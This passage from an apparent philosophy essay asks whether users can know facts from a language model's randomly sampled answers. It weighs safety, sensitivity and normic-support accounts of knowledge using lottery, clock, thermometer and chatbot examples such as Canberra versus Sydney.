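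This difference may not matter much. Imagine two programs that each answer "Canberra" 999 times in a thousand and "Sydney" once. One samples from the model's probabilities. The other always takes the most probable token, "Canberra", but a loose component replaces it with "Sydney" at random, once in a thousand runs. The program with the loose component is like the clock, so if Broncano-Berrocal's reply is right, its users would know the capital, while users of the sampling program would not. Yet the programs are wrong equally often, and no user could tell them apart. Anyone who finds it arbitrary to treat these users differently must say that both groups know the capital or that neither does.

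So the clock example does not establish that sampled answers can be known. It mainly challenges the view that a random event that could have led to error, but did not happen, is enough to rule out knowledge.

### Human informants

People's answers vary too. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they judge the same chest X-ray on separate occasions. Even a teacher who knows the capital of Australia may occasionally say "Sydney" by a slip of the tongue. If any chance of a false answer prevented knowledge, no pupil could learn the capital by taking the teacher's word, and most of what people know from one another would be in doubt.

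Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, warns against a similar double standard in science. Scientists who use no AI still face some uncertainty, because inductive reasoning can always go wrong. He therefore suggests that requiring full transparency from an AI system before trusting its results may be too demanding. Peters is writing about systems whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Randomness is a separate problem, but his comparison applies to it just as well.

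A safety theorist could concede that a patient doesn't know what a wavering radiologist tells them, but would want to treat the teacher differently. One possible reason is that human slips cluster. Suppose the teacher is exhausted on one day in twenty, and on those days says "Sydney" one time in fifty, but never makes the mistake when rested. The overall rate is one in a thousand, the same as the model's. Yet on nineteen days out of twenty the teacher is in no danger of a slip, and a pupil who asks then forms a safe belief. The model has that one in a thousand chance of error every time it receives the same prompt at the same settings, so none of its answers is free of the risk.

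This reply needs evidence that human errors cluster so neatly. Rested people make slips too. If every statement a person makes has a small chance of being a slip, the teacher is in the same position as the model. The teacher would probably notice a slip and correct it, which models seldom do with their wrong answers, but people miss some of their slips.

The comparison therefore casts doubt on the third premise of the argument from the random draw, which treats a false answer as a close possibility however improbable it was. A safety theorist who wants to keep that premise and still accept that people can know things from ordinary testimony has to explain why a randomly drawn false answer is a closer possibility than a slip of the tongue. The comparison does not support claims to know an answer when the model is wrong a quarter of the time, because people would not ordinarily claim to know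 something from a human source who was wrong that often.

### Screening out errors

In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) argues that generative models can contribute to knowledge when scientists use them alongside methods for catching errors. His main concern is what he calls corrosive hallucination, which misleads people about something that matters to their conclusions and occurs when nobody has a method for identifying when such errors are more likely. Researchers who have such a method can work around the errors.

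He gives two examples from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of molecules, but sometimes predicts plausible structure where there is none. During training, its developers penalised physically impossible results, such as atoms that lie too close together. The system also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, and the parts with high scores have matched later experiments well. GenCast produces many weather forecasts from different random starting points, and forecasters treat a result as doubtful when the forecasts disagree about it.

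GenCast's developers tested whether this disagreement is a good sign of likely error. They compared how far the individual forecasts spread around their average with how far that average was from the actual weather. The ratio of spread to error stayed close to one over a range of forecast periods, which means the forecasts disagreed about as much as their average was wrong. The random variation is useful to people who rely on the model, because a single forecast would not show them how large the error is likely to be.

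The philosopher Eamon Duede would object that AI only suggests hypotheses, and that scientists gain their justification later, from experiments. Rathkopf answers that people reasonably act on the predictions before anyone has tested them. Backcountry skiers, for example, plan their day with a service that draws on GenCast. He concludes that screening out errors makes a process more reliable and that, for reliabilists, reliability is the key property that turns a true belief into knowledge.

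That conclusion alone does not answer the safety objection, because the belief that a lottery ticket has lost is also extremely reliable. To persuade someone who denies that this belief is knowledge, a defender must show that screening makes errors remote possibilities as well as rare.

Rerunning a model makes wrong answers rarer. Suppose a user asks the old OpenAI model for the height of Mount Bartle Frere five times, and believes the answer only if all five runs agree. With the probabilities Simmons found, all five will give 1,611 metres about 24% of the time and 1,622 metres about 0.07% of the time. The odds that an answer is right are about 325 to 1 if it passes this test, compared with 3.2 to 1 for a single run. But it would still be a matter of chance that the five runs didn't all give the same wrong answer. A lottery machine also draws several balls, and nobody thinks that adding another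 would let ticket holders know from the odds alone that they had lost.

Matching answers can also mislead. Simmons's irrelevant sentence about a bank account raised GPT-4o's probability of giving the outdated height to 67.9%. With that sentence in the prompt, a user who followed the same rule of five matching answers would be about 42 times more likely to accept the false height than the true one.

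Checks that do not depend on the draw are more promising. A physical constraint or a comparison with past experiments can stop an error whichever answer is drawn, much as the copyeditors do in Pritchard's newspaper example. Such a check is also the independent support he already accepts. Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in the same way. A person who simply believes a chatbot's first answer has no such check.

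## Does the draw change the truth of the belief or which belief is formed?

The argument from the random draw compares a sampled answer to a lottery ticket, but the two draws affect different things. In a lottery, the draw determines whether "my ticket has lost" is true, and the woman who relies on the odds would believe it whatever the result. When someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, the draw determines which city the model names, and therefore which belief the user forms, but the capital is the same whatever the draw.

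This matters because the basic safety condition concerns a single proposition. The woman with the ticket fails it because she could easily have held the same belief and been wrong. The user would fail it only if there were a close world in which they believe that Canberra is the capital and it isn't. In such a world, Australia would have put its government in another city, which no draw could cause. In the world where the model prints "Sydney", the user does not believe that Canberra is the capital, so that world is irrelevant to the test.

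On this reading, sampling does not prevent the user from knowing. Sosa's version of the condition fits this reading because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it concerns only the proposition that the person actually believes.

But this test is too easy to pass. The height of Mount Bartle Frere does not vary with the draw either, so a user who reads "1,611 metres" has a safe belief even though the old OpenAI model gives the outdated figure about a quarter of the time. A user would also have a safe belief about Australia's capital if a program picked a city at random from an atlas and happened to pick Canberra. Anyone who defends sampled answers because the capital is a fixed fact must also defend that program's answer.

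### Sums settled by a coin

Philosophers first met this problem in mathematics. The encyclopedia describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, with no idea which is right. The coin selects the first, which is a necessary truth. Since it is true in every possible world, there is no world in which the person believes it falsely. The belief therefore passes the basic test, but the person doesn't know that 42 × 17 = 714.

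A variant with a calculator is closer to the case of a language model. In *Global Safety* (Hirvelä, 2019), Paige enters 12 × 13 into a calculator that, unknown to her, is broken and generates answers at random. It shows 156, and she believes it. Like the chatbot's user, she trusts a device that could have shown her a different answer, though the fact itself could not have been different. But the broken calculator is no more likely to show 156 than many other numbers, while the model in the capital example gives the right city 999 times in a thousand.

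Written sources can create the same problem. Roland and Cogburn (2011), in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, imagine a man browsing shelves full of books on astrology and telepathy, which he takes seriously. He picks up a book on homeopathy at random and reads that water is H2O, which many philosophers regard as another necessary truth. His belief could not have been false, but he was lucky to open that book rather than one of its neighbours.

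Pritchard at first dealt with such cases by limiting his account to contingent truths, which could have been false. Hirvelä replies that some contingent truths cause the same trouble, and gives an example from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Because of how the local frogs evolved, every frog he could easily have met is green, so his belief is true in all close worlds. He still doesn't know the frog's colour, because he can't tell green from red. It is also a contingent truth that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but this is at least as stable as the colour of the frogs, so Pritchard's early restriction would not exclude it.

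Hirvelä also gives a non-mathematical reason for looking beyond the actual belief. Suppose a football team wins 2–0, and in most close worlds it wins by more. The exact score could easily have been different, but the team's fans were not lucky, because they would have been at least as happy with the other results. Whether an outcome is lucky depends on the alternatives to it. Similarly, a user who reads "The capital is Canberra" is lucky if many of the other likely draws were false, but not if they were "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

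### Globalised safety

Williamson gave the basic remedy in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He says that a person who believes a mathematical truth because of a coin toss lacks knowledge because the same method could "just as easily" have led to a false belief in something else. Pritchard took a similar line in 2009 and developed it in 2012, arguing that what matters is how the person forms beliefs in similar circumstances, whatever those beliefs turn out to be about. Zhao states the resulting condition roughly as follows:

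A person's belief that p, formed on basis B, is globally safe if and only if, in every close world where the person forms a belief on basis B, that belief is true.

Unlike the basic condition, this one also includes close worlds where the person believes something other than p. Paige now fails, because she could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 157. Fred fails because he could easily have looked at something red and believed that it was green. The chatbot's user may fail for the same reason. If they base their belief on the model's answer, the world in which the model prints "Sydney" and they believe it now counts against them. A ticket still differs from an answer, but that difference no longer helps the user meet the condition.

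Williamson's phrase "just as easily" fits a coin toss that selects the false sum half the time, but not a model that gives the wrong capital once in a thousand runs. The coin toss is therefore a good reason to consider beliefs with other contents, but it does not show that any chance of forming a false belief, however small, rules out knowledge.

Roland and Cogburn object that a belief can be globally safe without being knowledge. In their example, Sam's calculator is broken, but a benevolent demon makes sure it shows only correct answers. Sam uses it to check whether 131,071 is prime, and it correctly shows that the number is prime. He could not easily have formed a false belief about this or any other calculation. Pritchard also requires that the person's own abilities help to explain why the belief is true. This deals with the case of the demon who changes strangers' socks, because that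 demon changes the facts to fit the belief. But nobody can change whether a number is prime, so Sam's demon adjusts the display to fit the facts, as a working calculator would, and Sam does nothing different from someone using a working one.

In a later paper, *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (Roland and Cogburn, 2024; first online 2022), they argue that this kind of case defeats Pritchard's whole account, and that restating safety in terms of risk doesn't help. They end with what they call a radical suggestion, that the trouble in these cases may lie with the belief and not with luck, because someone who copies a sum from a screen may not understand it well enough to believe it. If so, necessary truths pose no special problem for safety.

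The demon example is meant to show that a belief can pass the globalised test without being knowledge. It does not help the chatbot's user, because the argument from the random draw requires only that a belief which fails the test is not knowledge. The suggestion about understanding would be more useful to the user, since it removes one reason for globalising the condition, but it is hard to apply to geography. Someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia understands the claim, but would still not know it if the name came from a random page of an atlas.

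The verdict that Sam doesn't know is also open to doubt. Suppose a company fitted its chatbot with a hidden filter that replaced every false answer with the true one before users saw it. They would seem to have an unusually good source of information, even if they had never heard of the filter. It is not obvious why a demon who does the same should prevent Sam from knowing.

### Which other beliefs count

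A globalised condition needs a limit, because almost everyone could easily have formed a false belief about something. The natural limit is to count only beliefs that are relevantly similar, for example in their subject matter, their grounds and the circumstances in which people form them. Williamson's version counts a false belief if its proposition is close to the original one and the person forms it on a close basis in a close world.

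Hirvelä complains that Williamson never explains when two propositions are close. Two possible definitions fail to explain the broken calculator. On the first, propositions are close if the same sentence can express both, as "the deer is behind the rock" expresses different propositions at different times. But "12 × 13 = 157" and "12 × 13 = 156" are different sentences. On the second, propositions are close if one is true in a world close to a world where the other is true, but "12 × 13 = 157" is not true in any world.

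Hirvelä instead looks at the question the person is trying to answer. Sofia points at an apple in a bowl and believes that it is an apple. It is, but all the other fruit in the bowl is convincing plastic. She doesn't know that it is an apple, because she could easily have pointed at a plastic orange and formed a false belief about what was in the bowl. She does know that there is a bowl on the table, since the plastic fruit bears on a different question. Hirvelä therefore counts only false answers to the person's own question, formed by the same method, against knowledge, and adds that the method must generally produce true beliefs.

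This limit excludes a chatbot's false answers to questions the user didn't ask. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia might easily have asked for an obscure person's date of birth instead and got a false answer, but that doesn't count against them because it answers a different question. "Sydney" still counts, because it is a false answer to the question they asked. The model's two candidate answers are a simpler case than many in the literature, because the propositions that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is the capital are close on any sensible account.

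Limiting the condition to one question also helps with longer replies. Suppose a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and has ten million inhabitants, and the user believes both claims. The second claim is false, but it answers a different question from the first, so a safety theorist can assess the two beliefs separately. Without that limit, believing the whole reply might count as relevantly similar to believing its first half, and the false population figure would then make the user's belief about the capital unsafe.

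Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, argues that globalised safety is too restrictive. In one of his examples, reported by Zhao, Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended and is told it was a draw. The customers are reliable about who won or lost but often get the scores wrong, and this one could easily have given her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, although she could easily have formed a false belief by asking the same person the same question.

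A model can vary in the same way. When asked for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, it might write "about 1,600 metres" on one run and "1,622 metres" on another. A user who reads the first answer seems to know roughly how high the mountain is, despite the risk of getting the second instead. The safety theorist could say that the rough height and the exact height answer different questions, but the user typed only one question. Hirvelä would look at what the user wanted to find out, but admits that this gives only rough guidance.

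Zhao's own dilemma concerns beliefs about the source. Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is reliable about everything except one topic. He wrongly believes that MI6 keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. To hide this supposed secret, he tells Roger that MI6 does no such thing, which is true. Roger believes him. His belief is true only by luck, but he could not easily have formed a false belief about MI6 by trusting Novak. A safety theorist could still call the belief unsafe because Roger might easily have formed the false belief that Novak was sincere.

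But Lackey's creationist teacher also says something true that she doesn't believe. If she had to hide her views, her pupils could easily have formed the false belief that she accepts evolution, yet on Zhao's view they still learn about evolution from her. If false beliefs about the speaker count against safety, the pupils lose that knowledge. Chatbots raise the same issue, since a user may easily believe that a model looked up an answer when it only generated one. Counting that mistake would threaten what people learn from chatbots even when false answers were unlikely. Limiting the safety condition to the user's own question avoids this result, but it also makes Roger's belief safe, so the safety theorist has no explanation of what is wrong with it.

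### What is the user's basis?

A safety theorist who has fixed the question still has to describe the basis on which the user forms the belief. The following table gives four descriptions and applies globalised safety to each.

| Basis | False answers the user could have got on that basis | Is the belief about Canberra safe? | Is the belief that Mount Bartle Frere is 1,611 metres high safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
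| What this printed answer says | None | Yes | Yes |
| What this model says in reply to this question | "Sydney" once in a thousand runs, or "1,622" about once in four | Only if so rare an error is not close | No |
| What this model says on easy geography | Rare mistakes about capitals and similar facts | Only if such rare errors are not close | Does not apply, because published sources disagree about the height |
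| What chatbots say | Mistakes on every subject, many of them common | No | No |

This is a form of the generality problem, which philosophers first raised against theories that define knowledge or justification by the reliability of a method. Such a theory needs a reason to prefer one description of the method to another, because the level of reliability may depend on the description.

The problem of how broadly to describe a belief's basis is simpler for a strict safety condition than for a theory of reliability. Under a theory of reliability, a broader description can raise or lower the proportion of true beliefs. A strict safety condition allows no false belief in any close world, and a broader description only adds worlds to the test, so it can never make an unsafe belief safe. If a user's belief is unsafe when we consider only this model's replies to this question, a defender of sampled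 answers who wants a safe belief from the basis alone would have to choose the narrowest description, the printed answer itself.

That choice has some support. Pritchard allows that luck in obtaining evidence is harmless, as with the woman who happened to pass the door just as her colleague spoke. A user could say that they were lucky only in getting the sentence about Canberra, and that anyone who believes what it says will be right. Pritchard replies similarly to the atomic clock example. Hirvelä quotes him as saying we must hold fixed the person's actual evidence, which comes from a clock that works.

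Hirvelä thinks this approach goes too far, and adapts a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Tom has a fever and a box of thermometers that he reasonably trusts. He takes one at random, reads 38.2°C and believes it. The reading is right, but every other thermometer in the box is faulty. If the basis of his belief is the working thermometer he used, the belief is safe, yet he surely doesn't know his temperature. Similarly, if the basis is the printed answer, the random program with the atlas would also give its users safe beliefs, and the globalised condition would make no difference. The woman at the door, by contrast, was in no danger of hearing something false, because if she had walked past a minute later, she would have heard nothing.

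Tom's case does not show that the user is equally ignorant, because nearly all his thermometers were faulty and nearly all the model's draws are right. If 999 thermometers in a thousand worked, many people would say that Tom knew his temperature.

Williamson also draws fine distinctions between bases, but his examples do not support treating each printed answer as a separate basis. In one, taken from the philosophers Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. Williamson says the drinker knows the water is pure, because the process that would have led to a false belief is very different from the actual one. A run that prints "Canberra" and a run that prints "Sydney" differ much less, because they share the model, the prompt and the probabilities, and differ only in the random draw. Hirvelä objects that Williamson's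 standard is vague, since a real barn and a convincing barn front also differ a good deal. But on any reasonable reading, these two runs involve the same process.

There are also good reasons not to describe the basis as broadly as "what chatbots say". The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks backwards until it is a blur. They know it is a pencil when they are close to it. If looking from close up and looking from across the room counted as the same basis, the mistakes they could easily make from across the room would mean that they didn't know it was a pencil even when close. A chatbot's answers about famous capitals differ in a similar way from its answers about obscure people. Pritchard's argument relies on the broad description, which fits only a user who would believe a chatbot about anything.

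A better principle is that two situations involve different bases only if they differ in something that helps explain why the person gets things right. Hirvelä discusses Oscar, who sees a dachshund and knows that it is a dog, although he would also have mistaken a wolf for a dog. That possible mistake doesn't stop him from knowing, because he recognises the dachshund by features such as its long body and floppy ears, which a wolf lacks. The words "Canberra" and "Sydney" look different too, but someone who doesn't know the capital cannot use that difference to avoid a mistake. They would accept either name for the same reason, that the model gave it.

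This principle rules out the printed answer as the basis and supports one of the two middle rows of the table. It makes the user's belief about the mountain unsafe. For the capital, the choice between those rows makes no difference. On either basis, the user could have read "Sydney" and believed it, and whether their actual belief is safe depends on whether an error that occurs once in a thousand runs is a close possibility.

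## Does a small chance of error put error close by?

The argument from the random draw assumes that a false answer is a close possibility whenever the model had any chance of giving it. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance* (2009), Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio generalize this assumption as the Chance–Close World Principle: if a proposition has a chance above zero of being true, it is true in some close world. They think a safety theorist who accepts this principle must deny that we know almost anything about the future.

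### Counting the changes

The best support for the assumption comes from Pritchard, who measures closeness by how much would have to change. He counts a lottery win as close because only a few balls would have to fall differently. A false sampled answer seems even closer. A program can choose between the two cities by generating a number between 0 and 1 and printing "Canberra" if the number is below 0.999 and "Sydney" otherwise. The world with the false answer then differs from ours in one number inside one computer, without any malfunction or human mistake.

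A user whose number was 0.998 was surely no luckier than one whose number was 0.2, even though 0.998 is nearer to 0.999. The order of the cities along the line is arbitrary, and a programmer could put "Sydney" at the other end without changing what the users know. Distance along the line therefore differs from distance in Pritchard's sniper example. Pritchard thinks that luck comes in degrees, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he counts a person as luckier if a sniper misses by a centimetre than by a metre. If one false draw is close, it is close for everyone who asks that question at those settings.

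Counting changes also gives other doubtful results. The encyclopedia points out that fewer changes might be needed for a typesetting machine to glitch than for all seven balls to match one person's ticket. The newspaper reader would then be closer to error than the woman who relies on the odds, the reverse of what Pritchard wants.

*How to Play the Lottery Safely?* (Zhao 2020) argues against the measure with a different lottery. Lottie's ticket includes the number 13, and she believes from the odds alone that it will lose. A few hours later, a chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it can hardly fit through the chute that delivers the winning balls. For Lottie to win, somebody would now have to open the machine, notice the swollen ball and fix it. Because so much would have to change, her belief has become safe by Pritchard's measure. Yet she has learned nothing, and it would be bizarre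 if everyone with a 13 on their ticket had suddenly become better placed to know they would lose.

Pritchard could reply that safety is only one requirement for knowledge and that Lottie fails another. But then something other than safety explains why she doesn't know, and it might also explain the lack of knowledge in the ordinary lottery case.

Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, gives an extreme case, the Intergalactic Lottery. Each digit of the winning number comes from a different one of an astronomical number of planets, through a process that lasts nearly five thousand years. One planet's process is to wait for fungus to grow into the shape of a digit. A different winner would require enormous differences on many planets, so the world in which Annie's ticket wins is very far away. Yet she still doesn't seem to know, from the odds, that her ticket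 has lost.

These cases matter for models that reason before they answer. Suppose two models each name the wrong capital once in a thousand runs. One errs after a single bad draw, and the other only when hundreds of draws in its reasoning all go badly. If we measure safety by how many draws would have to change to produce an error, the second model's answer is much safer. Ochoa's lottery suggests that this greater distance from error would not by itself give the user knowledge.

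### Chance is everywhere

If any chance of error were enough to make error close, people would know much less than they think. In an example from Sosa, a woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The bag could snag, though this is very unlikely, and nearly everyone agrees that she knows where it will end up. In Jonathan Vogel's example, sixty golfers are about to play a par-three hole. We know that they will not all make a hole in one, although it is possible.

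Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio give the example of a marble dropped indoors. According to quantum mechanics, it has a tiny chance of tunnelling through the house and landing on the ground underneath. If every outcome with some chance of happening counts as close, nobody can know that the marble will land on the floor. Almost every belief about the future has some such chance of being false.

The golfers and the marble show that a person can know something despite some chance of error, but not that they can know it when that chance is one in a thousand. If each golfer had a one in a thousand chance of a hole in one, and their shots were independent, the probability that all sixty would succeed would be 1 in 10^180, which is smaller than the chance of winning any lottery. The chute is a better comparison. Most people would probably say that the woman knows where her rubbish is going even if one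 bag in a thousand gets stuck.

Pritchard has an answer to all of these. Sixty swings, with their timing, spin and wind, would have to go exactly right for every golfer to succeed. Similarly, if the chute has only a very slight fault, many details would have to change for a bag to catch on it. On this view, the woman still has knowledge and the false draw is still close. But it isn't obvious that a snag requires more change than a lottery win, since the bag might catch if it fell at a slightly different angle.

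The user's belief also differs from these in its timing. It is about a city that is already the capital, and the user forms it after the model's draw. The chance of "Sydney" was one in a thousand before the draw and is zero afterwards. Does the earlier chance still put error close by?

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio allow closeness to change over time. Suppose that yesterday you were likely to be drugged and hallucinating a tree at noon today. The person who planned to drug you has since died, and at noon you see a real tree. The hallucination is no longer a close possibility. But they also describe a lottery winner who has believed all along that she would win and has not yet heard the result. She could still easily have been wrong, because before the draw she was very likely to lose. The chatbot's user is more like this winner, because the random sampling of the answer is part of how the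 user came to have the belief, whereas the danger of the drug had passed before you looked at the tree.

### All close worlds or nearly all?

The philosopher John Greco saw that safety theorists have trouble explaining both the chute and the lottery. Zhao explains the problem using two versions of the safety condition. Strong safety allows no false belief in any close world, while weak safety requires truth only in most of them. Strong safety can explain why Lottie doesn't know, but it seems to rule out the woman's knowledge about her rubbish. Weak safety allows the woman to have that knowledge, but it makes Lottie's belief safe as well.

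To apply either version to a sampled answer, we also have to count false beliefs that name other cities, as globalised safety does. If a world where the model answers "Sydney" is close, the belief about Canberra is unsafe under strong safety. It is safe under weak safety, assuming that the close worlds divide between the answers roughly as the probabilities do, because the user is right in 99.9% of them. Pritchard's intermediate version, which allows no error in the closest worlds, gives the same result as strong safety if a false answer is as close as a lottery win.

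Requiring truth in most close worlds is too weak if we take "most" literally, because even the old OpenAI model is right about Mount Bartle Frere most of the time. Weak safety is more plausible if it requires truth in nearly all close worlds. The belief about the capital meets this requirement, but the belief about the mountain doesn't.

Anyone who adopts weak safety still has to address the lottery case. Sosa accepts that Lottie knows she will lose. He thinks people deny this because they confuse safety with sensitivity, the older condition that a person would not have held the belief if it were false. Lottie's belief fails that condition, since she would still have expected to lose if she had been holding the winning ticket. Zhao replies that the belief of the woman at the chute fails it too, since she would still have expected the bag to reach the basement if it had been about to snag.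 If people were confusing the two conditions, they should also deny that she knows where the bag is going, but they don't.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object on different grounds that weak safety can't exclude the lucky true beliefs that safety was supposed to exclude. In their example, someone strikes a reliable match and expects it to light. The friction fails, but a rare burst of radiation lights it anyway. She was lucky to be right, yet her belief is true in nearly all close worlds because such matches nearly always light in the normal way.

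A chatbot could produce the same kind of case. Suppose the model draws "Sydney", and a display fault changes it to "Canberra". The user's belief is true by accident, but it still satisfies weak safety because in almost every other run the model would have drawn "Canberra" and the display would have worked. A defender of weak safety therefore needs another condition to deny that this user knows the capital, even if ordinary users of the same model do know it.

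### Five thousand users

A defender of strong safety might keep the condition but say that only a high chance of error, rather than any chance, makes error close. For example, a washing machine that is very likely to break down could easily break down. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this weaker idea the High Chance–Close Possibility Principle, and their main argument is that it causes problems too.

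Suppose a huge number of people each drop a marble at the same moment, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor. With enough marbles, at least one will probably tunnel through the floor. By the weaker principle, there is then a close world in which one does, and the person who dropped it has a false belief in that world. Under strong safety, that person doesn't know where their marble will land. Everyone is in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to single out one of them. But if none of them knows, then what each person knows about their own marble depends on how many other people are dropping marbles.

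Tunnelling would become likely only with an absurd number of marbles, but a rare chatbot error becomes likely with a realistic number of users. If the model has a 0.1% chance of answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and 5,000 people ask, the chance that at least one of them gets "Sydney" is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. So the model's only user might know the capital, then lose that knowledge once the model became popular.

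Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio see three ways to avoid this conclusion without becoming sceptics: adopt weak safety, deny that even a high chance makes an outcome close, or judge closeness from a particular person's position. The third makes other people's marbles irrelevant, but the problem returns because one person may have beliefs about a great many marbles. They consider giving extra weight to whatever matters most in that person's life, but then someone might know that a friend will survive the night and not know the same about a stranger, just because they care less about the stranger. It works better to judge closeness separately for each belief.

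That deals with the 5,000 users, because each person's belief about Canberra now depends only on their own draw. It leaves open whether a one in a thousand chance of "Sydney" is close to that belief.

### Williamson's reply

Williamson denies that a chance of error, even a high one, always puts error close by. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he says that some of the central issues they raise affect "all but the most extreme theories of knowledge", so safety theorists are not alone in needing an answer. His own answer, in *Probability and Danger* (Williamson, 2009), is that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure".

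Williamson argues from the everyday meaning of "safe" that being safe means being at no risk, in the sense that the bad outcome happens in no close world. If a bullet hits someone, they were not safe from it. If someone was safe from each possible gunman, they were safe from all of them together. Both inferences look valid, but neither would be if "safe" meant "at small risk", because people are sometimes hit by bullets that were unlikely to hit them, and small risks from many gunmen can add up to a large one.

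He then has to explain how a person can be at no risk of an outcome that has some chance of occurring. He suggests that a world may not count as close because an event in it goes against a relevant trend in ours, even if no strict law rules the event out. Dropped marbles always land on the floor, so a world in which a marble tunnels through the floor is not close.

This could help the chatbot's user, because the answer "Sydney" goes against the trend of the other 999 runs and so may not be close either. But a lottery win goes against a much stronger trend, and Williamson still denies that a person can know from the odds that a ticket will lose. He allows that they might know it on another basis, for example by deducing it from something else they know about their future. The chatbot's user also has another basis, since they believe the model and may never have thought about odds. That alone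 doesn't show their belief is safe, because the draw could still have given them a false one.

Williamson's first inference creates a further difficulty. One user in a thousand reads "Sydney" and believes it, and by the same reasoning that user was not safe from error. If the other 999 were safe, then some users were safer than others, although nothing distinguished them until the model drew its answers. Williamson could accept this, since he has never claimed that people can tell whether they are safe. But then we can't use his theory to determine in advance whether a user who trusts the next answer will be safe.

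### A thousand answers

Suppose a user asks a model 1,000 questions, each in a new conversation, and each answer has a 0.999 chance of being true. If the answers are sampled independently, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so there is more likely than not to be a mistake among them. In this case, every answer happens to be true.

If a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is compatible with knowledge, the user seems to know each answer. They could then join the answers into one long statement and deduce that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes multiple-premise closure, the rule that if you know two things and correctly deduce a third from them, you know the third. By applying this rule repeatedly, the user would come to know that the whole list is correct. But it is hard to believe that anyone could know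 this just by trusting a source that had a 63% chance of making at least one mistake.

Someone who accepts weak safety can reject the rule. The user would then know each answer on the list but not that the list is free of mistakes, and many people would say the same about a long reference book. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio warn that rejecting the rule causes problems even for simple practical reasoning, which combines two premises. You might know that the shop closes at six and that you should leave now if it does, yet not know that you should leave now. The problem seems tolerable for short arguments, though. Two premises with a 0.999 chance each are both true with a chance of about 0.998, so the conclusion fails to be knowledge only if the premises barely qualified.

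Williamson keeps the rule. If the user's beliefs are all safe, and they base their belief in the whole list on those beliefs, that belief is safe too. He accepts that people can know some objectively improbable truths, so a person could know the list was free of mistakes even when an informed bystander would have bet against it.

A sceptic about sampled answers avoids the problem by denying that the user knows any of the 1,000 answers. But the same calculation applies to 1,000 entries in an encyclopaedia whose editors let through one mistake per thousand entries. The sceptic would have to deny that readers know those entries too, or explain why random sampling threatens knowledge more than editors' mistakes do.

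Risk can also build up within a single answer. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe Suzy, who is about to make a chain of a million deductions, each with a one in a million chance of error. Her chance of making no mistakes is again about 37%. If she makes none, each step seems to extend her knowledge, so she seems to know the conclusion. John, who can't follow the deductions, has overheard only the last line. He believes it but doesn't seem to know it. Yet Suzy and John are right and wrong in exactly the same worlds, so safety can't explain the difference between them.

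Someone who reads only a reasoning model's final answer is in a position like John's. The model may well be far more accurate than Suzy. But if John's problem is that he can't follow the reasoning, and not just that Suzy is likely to make a mistake, greater accuracy won't solve it.

### Would the user have believed otherwise?

All of this assumes that safety correctly explains the judgement about lotteries. Ebert et al. (2018) note that philosophers also use that judgement to test other conditions on knowledge, including sensitivity and conditions based on what is normal. These could lead to different conclusions about a sampled answer.

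Sensitivity distinguishes the two women with losing tickets without relying on close draws. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would have printed different numbers, and the woman who read it would not have believed that she had lost. The woman who relied on the odds would still have believed that she had lost.

The chatbot's user is like the newspaper's reader in this respect. If Australia had kept its government in Melbourne, books and websites would have said so, and a model trained on them would almost certainly have answered "Melbourne". The user would not have believed that Canberra was the capital, so their belief is sensitive, even though it fails strong safety if rare draws count as close possibilities. This result depends on how we imagine the fact being different. If the government had moved away from Canberra last week, a model trained before then would still answer "Canberra".

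Sensitivity is much too easy to satisfy in the mountain case, however. Suppose the 2016 survey had found a height of 1,605 metres. Websites would then have given either 1,605 or the outdated 1,622, and the model would have printed one of those. The user would not have believed 1,611 metres, so their actual belief in that figure is sensitive, even though the model had about a one in four chance of misleading them.

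Nozick's full theory has a second condition that helps with this. According to the encyclopedia, the person must also be such that they would believe the proposition if it were true. The mountain is 1,611 metres high, but the user could very easily have read "1,622" and believed that instead, so they fail this condition. Whether they meet it for the capital depends on whether "Sydney" was an easy possibility when it had a one in a thousand chance, so the same dispute about closeness remains.

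Sensitivity also has problems. It implies that the woman at the chute doesn't know where her rubbish is going. Nozick also had to deny that people always know what they correctly deduce from a single thing they know. Many philosophers find that harder to accept than denying it for deductions from long lists of things they know.

### Would the error need an explanation?

Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* starts with a case about evidence. A hundred people attended a concert, but the organisers sold only one ticket, so 99 of them were gatecrashers. Joe was there. Most of us would hesitate to accuse him on this evidence, and in many countries a court would not find against him. But if a witness said she had clearly seen him climb the fence, we would usually believe her, even though witnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time.

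Smith explains this by what it would take for each kind of evidence to mislead us. If the witness said she saw Joe climb the fence and he didn't, something must have gone wrong, such as a lie or a mistake about who he was. If we have only the numbers, Joe could be the one person with a ticket without anything abnormal having happened, since somebody had to be. Smith says evidence gives a belief "normic support" when the belief could be false, given that evidence, only if something abnormal had happened, so that the error would need an explanation.

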